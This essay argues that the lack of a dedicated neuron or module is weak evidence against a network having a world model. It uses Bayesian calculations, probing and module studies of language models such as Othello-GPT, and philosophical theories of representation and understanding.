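A network can have a world model without having a dedicated cell or module for it. Othello-GPT, for example, represents the board along directions that span many neurons, and it uses this representation to predict legal moves. Researchers who find no dedicated cell or module and conclude that the network has no world model are assuming, often without saying so, that a world model would have a neuron or part of its own. That assumption comes naturally to anyone used to ordinary software, since a chess program stores the position in a data structure that a programmer can point to.

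If the lack of a dedicated cell proved that language models have no world model, it would prove the same about people. Miessler (2025), in *Do Humans Really Have World Models?*, imagines cutting a brain open: "We don't see magic world model cells", just neurons and their connections, as in a language model. Yet people tend to assume that humans have real world models and that language models have fake ones or none. The essay is informal, but it makes a fair case for holding both to the same standard.

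### How much a failed search should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a failed search. The odds of a world model after the failure are the odds before it, multiplied by

P(failure, if there is a world model) / P(failure, if there is none).

As an illustration, suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 that a network has a world model, or odds of 1 to 1. Most world models found so far in networks are distributed, so a search for a single cell might fail, say, 95% of the time even when a world model exists. When none exists, the search always fails. A failed search therefore changes the odds to 0.95 to 1, which lowers the probability only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.95/1.95, or about 0.49.

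A failed probe can be much stronger evidence against a world model when the search was thorough. Suppose researchers have tried several descriptions of the state in every layer, with enough data to recover something the network is known to represent. Such a search might miss a real world model 20% of the time. If there is no world model, it might fail 95% of the time rather than always, because probes sometimes succeed for the wrong reasons. If the odds of a world model were even beforehand, the failure lowers its probability to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.95), or about 0.17.

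The argument from absence has an unstated premise, that a world model would have a dedicated cell and that the search would find it. If we were 95% sure of this, a failed search would have a probability of only 0.05 given a world model, and the same formula would lower our estimate from 0.5 to 0.05. So the argument is valid for someone who has good reason to expect a cell, but the evidence from Othello, mazes and street maps is against expecting one. That could change if most neurons turn out to have one clear job, as Cammarata argues, since a cell search should then succeed more often. If searches failed 70% of the time when a world model was present, a failed search would lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.41.

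Repeating the search does not help much. Ten independent failures, each with a probability of 0.95, would lower the estimate to 0.37. But if the first search failed because the code is distributed, the next nine will fail for the same reason.

The absence of a dedicated cell also isn't evidence for a world model, even if real world models are distributed. To see why, we can divide the possibilities further, assuming that the search finds any such cell that exists.

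| Possibility | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A world model with its own cell | 0.025 | 0 |
| A distributed world model | 0.475 | 0.487 |
| No world model | 0.500 | 0.513 |

Failing to find a dedicated cell or module rules out a world model confined to one. It makes a distributed world model slightly more probable, but it also makes the absence of any world model more probable by the same proportion, so it doesn't favor either.

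### Ranking the null results

The same calculation can rank the ways a search might find nothing. The numbers are again illustrative, and each row starts from 0.5.

| What researchers failed to find | Chance of failure with a world model | Chance of failure without one | Probability of a world model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cell | 0.95 | 1 | 0.49 |
| A module | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| A state that well-controlled probes can read | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
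| Any effect of the state on the output | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

The absence of a dedicated module is only weak evidence that a network lacks a world model, because the parts of a network that implement a world model can also do other things, and a network without a world model can still have modules.

The last row concerns a causal world model, one that the network uses. A network could track the state of the world without using it, so this result would not be evidence against state tracking. The row also assumes that edits were tried in several layers and at several strengths. A single edit in one layer might easily fail half the time even if the network used a world model, so its failure would lower the estimate only to 0.34.

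Even thorough edits can fail to change the output if another part of the network produces it by itself. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a house hit at once by a grease fire and a lightning strike, either of which could have burned it down alone.

Yetman is less consistent about failed probes. He first says that a probe's failure is poor evidence that information is absent, and compares the probe to a child who cannot follow scavenger hunt clues that an adult could. Later he writes that if all attempted probes fail, we learn that the information is not there. The first statement is more accurate, because repeated failure shows only that the state isn't available in a simple form, as in the untrained Othello network.

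### What the comparison with brains establishes

Brains are good evidence that a world model does not need its own cell. A rat has a map of its surroundings, and stimulating place cells in a mouse can make it act as if it were elsewhere. But the map depends on many cells, and no known neuron carries all of it. The lack of a world model cell in an artificial network therefore cannot rule out a world model there.

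Artificial networks consist of neurons and connections, as brains do, but this does not show that they have world models. A network with random weights has the same kind of parts, and so did the classifier that relied on rulers to identify malignant skin lesions. We can therefore infer very little about what a network has learned from the kind of parts it has.

Brains are also less uniform than Miessler's description implies. Some neurons respond to particular places or people, and some regions, such as the hippocampus, are needed for particular abilities. A neuroscientist could find specialised cells and regions that contribute to a world model, but not a single "world model cell".

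Miessler's other argument is from introspection. When we imagine a ball rolling off a tilted table, an image appears, then words, and we don't know in advance which words we will use. Miessler suggests that this is much like a language model producing one token at a time. Even if that is right, it describes how people report what they know. The evidence for maps in animals comes from recordings and stimulation, and doesn't require the animal to be able to describe its map. Miessler also considers the objection that people can write down their thoughts, correct them and share them through education and science, and replies that AI systems can do this too with the right supporting tools.

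*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) develops the parallel more systematically, and argues that similar behaviour in similar environments points to similar internal models. In one of its examples, language models averaged 81.4% on a test of predicting the results of neuroscience studies, and human experts averaged 63.4%. On this view, language models acquire part of our world model because they learn from sentences that people wrote about the world.

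Behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system has a world model. Yetman imagines Maha, who is driving home along a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She might reach the school by using a mental map, by trying every road, or by following a rule such as "take every second right turn". She might also have a good map and still fail because a road is closed. The Manhattan networks are a real example, since they were almost equally good at ordinary routes but had very different internal maps.

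### What could count against a world model

If a world model can be anywhere in a network and take any form, the claim that a network has one may seem impossible to refute. After each failed probe, a defender could reply that the researchers had looked in the wrong layer or for the wrong variable. This reply is tempting because it was correct for Othello-GPT, which was found to represent "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

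Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, raise a related objection with Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer built from chains of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input chain and tips the first. Dominoes fall along one path if the machine finds a divisor and along another if it finds none. A model that tracks every domino can show only that a certain domino on the divisor path never fell because its neighbour never fell, but the more useful explanation is that 641 is prime.

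One could respond by adding "641 is prime" to the states that the world model tracks. Gupta and Pruthi object that if a world model can include any abstraction, defenders can explain away every failure by adding another one. A reviewer of their paper asked why including primality should make the idea untestable. Gupta and Pruthi replied that the idea becomes vague if people can change the level of abstraction without limit, so they had kept to the level that earlier research used.

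The reviewer's doubt seems justified. Primality is abstract, but whether a number is prime has a yes-or-no answer. Researchers could train a network to predict the dominoes, probe it for primality before the machine has finished its checks, and test the probe on new numbers. The probe could fail, so the idea can be refuted unless researchers can choose the variables after seeing the results.

To avoid this, they can decide in advance which variables to look for, which read-outs to allow and which layers to search. The following findings would then count against a world model:

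- The probes fail in every layer, although the same procedure recovers a variable that the network certainly represents.
- The probes succeed, but do just as well on the raw input or on an untrained network.
- The probes stop working when the variable no longer goes together with something simpler.
- Edits to the supposed state affect the output no more than equally large edits in random directions.
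- The network updates its state correctly in familiar cases but not in new ones that follow the same rules.

Claims about internal representations have already failed tests like these. Yetman describes a study in which Levinstein and Herrmann probed a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model for whether statements were true. The probes were between 72% and 97% accurate on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply when the same statements were negated, in some cases below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably detected something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

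A search for a whole map can also fail. The method located nearly every intersection in the Manhattan network trained on random walks, but it failed for most intersections in the one trained on the shortest routes. Either result was possible for either network, so the claim that the first one had a map could have failed the test.

These tests can refute a particular claim, such as that a network tracks the board in a linearly readable form. The claim that a network has some world model of something is too vague for them to refute and too broad to be worth defending.

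### What a module would add

Finding a dedicated module might be informative even if its absence shows little. In the last two years, researchers have looked in language models for counterparts of specialised brain networks. These include the language network; the "multiple demand" network, which is active during many difficult tasks; and the network for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe.

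The clearest evidence for separate groups of neurons comes from Han and colleagues, who used 46 tasks covering language and three kinds of reasoning. They compared pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the change in the answer. Then they took the neurons that contributed most on one task, replaced their activations with values from the other problem in the pair, and measured accuracy on other tasks. The table gives the average loss in accuracy.

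| Neurons disrupted | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

When the researchers grouped the tasks by shared neurons alone, the groups largely matched the four domains. In GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, the language tasks were separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. The separation between kinds of reasoning therefore seems to develop along with the ability to solve the problems, and not just to reflect their vocabulary. But the groups for physical and social reasoning, which are the most relevant to world models, were the least cleanly separated.

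Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, got much less encouraging results when they applied a method from brain imaging to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. To find theory-of-mind units, they compared activations on ten stories about a person's outdated belief with activations on ten about an outdated photograph. To find mathematics units, they compared activations on hard and easy arithmetic. Setting the top 1% of units to zero did no more damage to the relevant skill than removing random units, and on one mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing the mathematics units even hurt theory of mind more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

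Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement. Jamaa and colleagues chose units by how active they were, whereas Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, and a very active neuron may have little effect on the answer. Jamaa and colleagues also took their units from the residual stream (the output of each transformer block), where single coordinates are not a natural place to look for specialisation, while Han and colleagues studied the hidden neurons of MLPs. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence that Jamaa and colleagues' method is a poor way to find modules than that modules don't exist.

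Modules need not match the divisions people would choose. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes experiments that disabled theory-of-mind units in 20 language models. The results suggest that some of these units also support pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

Specialised regions can also arise because engineers encourage them. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) used a training objective that gives a network's units a spatial layout. The network developed regions that responded to language and to difficult tasks. It also developed a theory-of-mind region of 598 units, which was much less selective. Han and colleagues point out that this work did not test whether the regions overlap or how they affect the network's performance.

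### A module made of one or two directions

A module also need not be a set of neurons. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of directions that a model needs to judge whether short arguments are valid. One argument starts from a pink desk and the rule that the desk is pink if it is cool, and concludes that it must be cool. (This is invalid, because a desk could be pink without being cool.)

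At a chosen layer, they replaced the activation vector h at every token with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ),

where μ is the average activation on unrelated text and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula keeps whatever varies along those directions and resets everything else to its average. They trained U so that the model's answers stayed as close as possible to its normal ones, then repeated the search with different numbers of directions.

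Two directions out of 4,096 at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one out of 3,840 at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B, were enough to preserve the models' logical judgments, including on arguments with made-up words. Keeping only these directions badly impaired general knowledge, working memory and multiplication. Removing only these directions reduced logical accuracy to about chance and left the other abilities largely intact.

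The directions are therefore separable from the rest of the model in both ways. But each can involve thousands of coordinates, so someone looking for a group of logic neurons in the residual stream could have missed them.

The directions that Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest are a core machinery for logic probably just carry a result to the layers that produce the answer, after earlier layers have done most of the reasoning. One direction can pass on only one number per token, which is enough for a verdict of "valid" or "invalid" but not for the contents of the premises. Probes could also read the verdict almost perfectly at about the same depth.

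This example also shows that finding a module is weak evidence of a world model. An argument's validity does not depend on facts about the world, so a network could have this module without keeping track of any. In the illustrative numbers above, a module turns up in 40% of networks with a world model and 30% of those without one, so finding it would raise the estimated probability of a world model only from 0.5 to 0.57. The main value of finding a module is practical. A module for physical reasoning, for example, would give researchers a smaller part of the network to probe for the positions and masses of objects, and a natural target for edits.

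### When an internal pattern represents the world

Philosophers disagree about whether an internal pattern that matches the world also represents it. One family of theories starts from structural correspondence, where relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. Place cells are the standard example, because cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On this account, the correspondence lies in relations among many cells, so it would be odd to expect a map in a single on-or-off neuron.

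Correspondence alone is not enough for representation, because it is too easy to find. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that a system must also use the correspondence. Suppose neurons differed slightly in colour and their shades happened to match some pattern in a person's surroundings. The shades would not represent the pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron.

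In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) sets two requirements for a network to use a structural correspondence. The network's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the network's success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented. The second requirement excludes coincidences. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not explain how the frog catches flies.

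These requirements resemble the conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg place on world models. The read-out must be simple, which limits how easily a correspondence can arise, and what it reads must play a causal role, which ensures that the network uses it. Othello-GPT meets both requirements.

Language models pose a harder problem, because the structure of the world and the statistics of text usually match. A model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" might rely on a relation between countries and capitals or on a relation between words. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and most people don't hear about it. "Warsaw" would then be wrong, but it would still be the best prediction of what people write.

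Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on facts about the world or on word statistics. People may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the cities mentioned most often, and see which change improves its performance more. Good performance means predicting probable words if the model was trained only to predict text, but it can mean giving true answers if people also trained the model by rating its answers. A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues came close to this test. Moving activations away from a city's true coordinates made two models worse at naming its country, but the study did not compare this with changes based on word statistics.

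Yetman defends a somewhat different account, in which an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. The information condition is easy to meet by itself. In the earlier example of 64 variables mixed across 64 neurons, the sign of any one neuron carries about 0.007 bits of information about each variable. Whether a state counts as a representation therefore depends mostly on the other three conditions.

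Yetman contrasts representation with a look-up table, which can only return stored answers. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12. He argues that Othello-GPT is not such a table, because it predicts legal moves after sequences it never saw in training. He also argues that probes and edits show it meets all four conditions. His second case is a GPT language model from a 2022 study by Patel and Pavlick, who showed it 60 pairs of colour names and numerical colour codes, then asked it to name new codes. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had an unfamiliar name but the relations between colours stayed the same, and 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random.

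Unlike Williams, Yetman does not require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map. This position is sensible for cases like the Manhattan network, which can have a good map and yet make illegal turns.

### Does training make the pattern about the world?

Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the activations of language models refer to things in the world, according to both informational and structural theories of representation.

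Teleosemantic theories add a condition about history. They hold that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and that it gets this function from the process that preserved the state. Frogs snap at small black moving things, and evolution preserved the habit because those things were usually food, so on this view a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models can meet this condition without bodies or senses, because their internal states have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and training can give those states the function of carrying information about it.

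*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, disputes the claim about training. It argues that training on text gives a model's internal states the function of tracking which words occur together, and that later fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. On this view, neither function concerns the world itself. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, similarly objects that the selection history of language models gets its connection with the world from human raters.

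The strength of the sceptics' case depends on why training rewards an answer such as "Warsaw". Their case is strong if the only reason is that people write "Warsaw", at least for models that have learned only to predict text. It is weaker if training rewards the answer partly because it is true, as raters might, though raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

This dispute is about what an internal map represents, not whether the network has one. A network that represented Manhattan's streets only as a pattern in taxi routes could still use that pattern to find a route between two intersections. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* itself concludes that at least one ability relevant to the world, understanding, does not require representations directed at the world. None of these theories requires a representation to have its own neuron or module.

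### World models and understanding

Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model would not amount to understanding, at least if it only tracks states and how they change. Besides the domino computer, they discuss mathematical proofs and Niels Bohr's model of the atom. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. In Bohr's model, electrons jump between fixed orbits, and someone could picture the jumps perfectly without knowing that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that having a world model would not be enough to show that an AI system understands, but they do not claim that AI systems cannot understand.

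Others treat understanding as a matter of degree. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three levels: having concepts, representing facts and changes in the world (which includes state tracking), and grasping principles that connect many facts. They argue that language models show signs of all three, alongside many cruder shortcuts.

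In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) gives a definition that is easier to meet. A system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing modelled, and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured". Their internal variables may not match the natural ones, and their competence often consists of many locally reliable pieces with few general principles to unite them.

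Othello-GPT fits this description well, because it represents the board accurately and uses many rules about particular squares. Gupta and Pruthi could accept this and still deny that the network understands Othello, because they set a higher standard for understanding than Freeborn does. Their objection would apply equally if the network represented the board in 64 labelled neurons.
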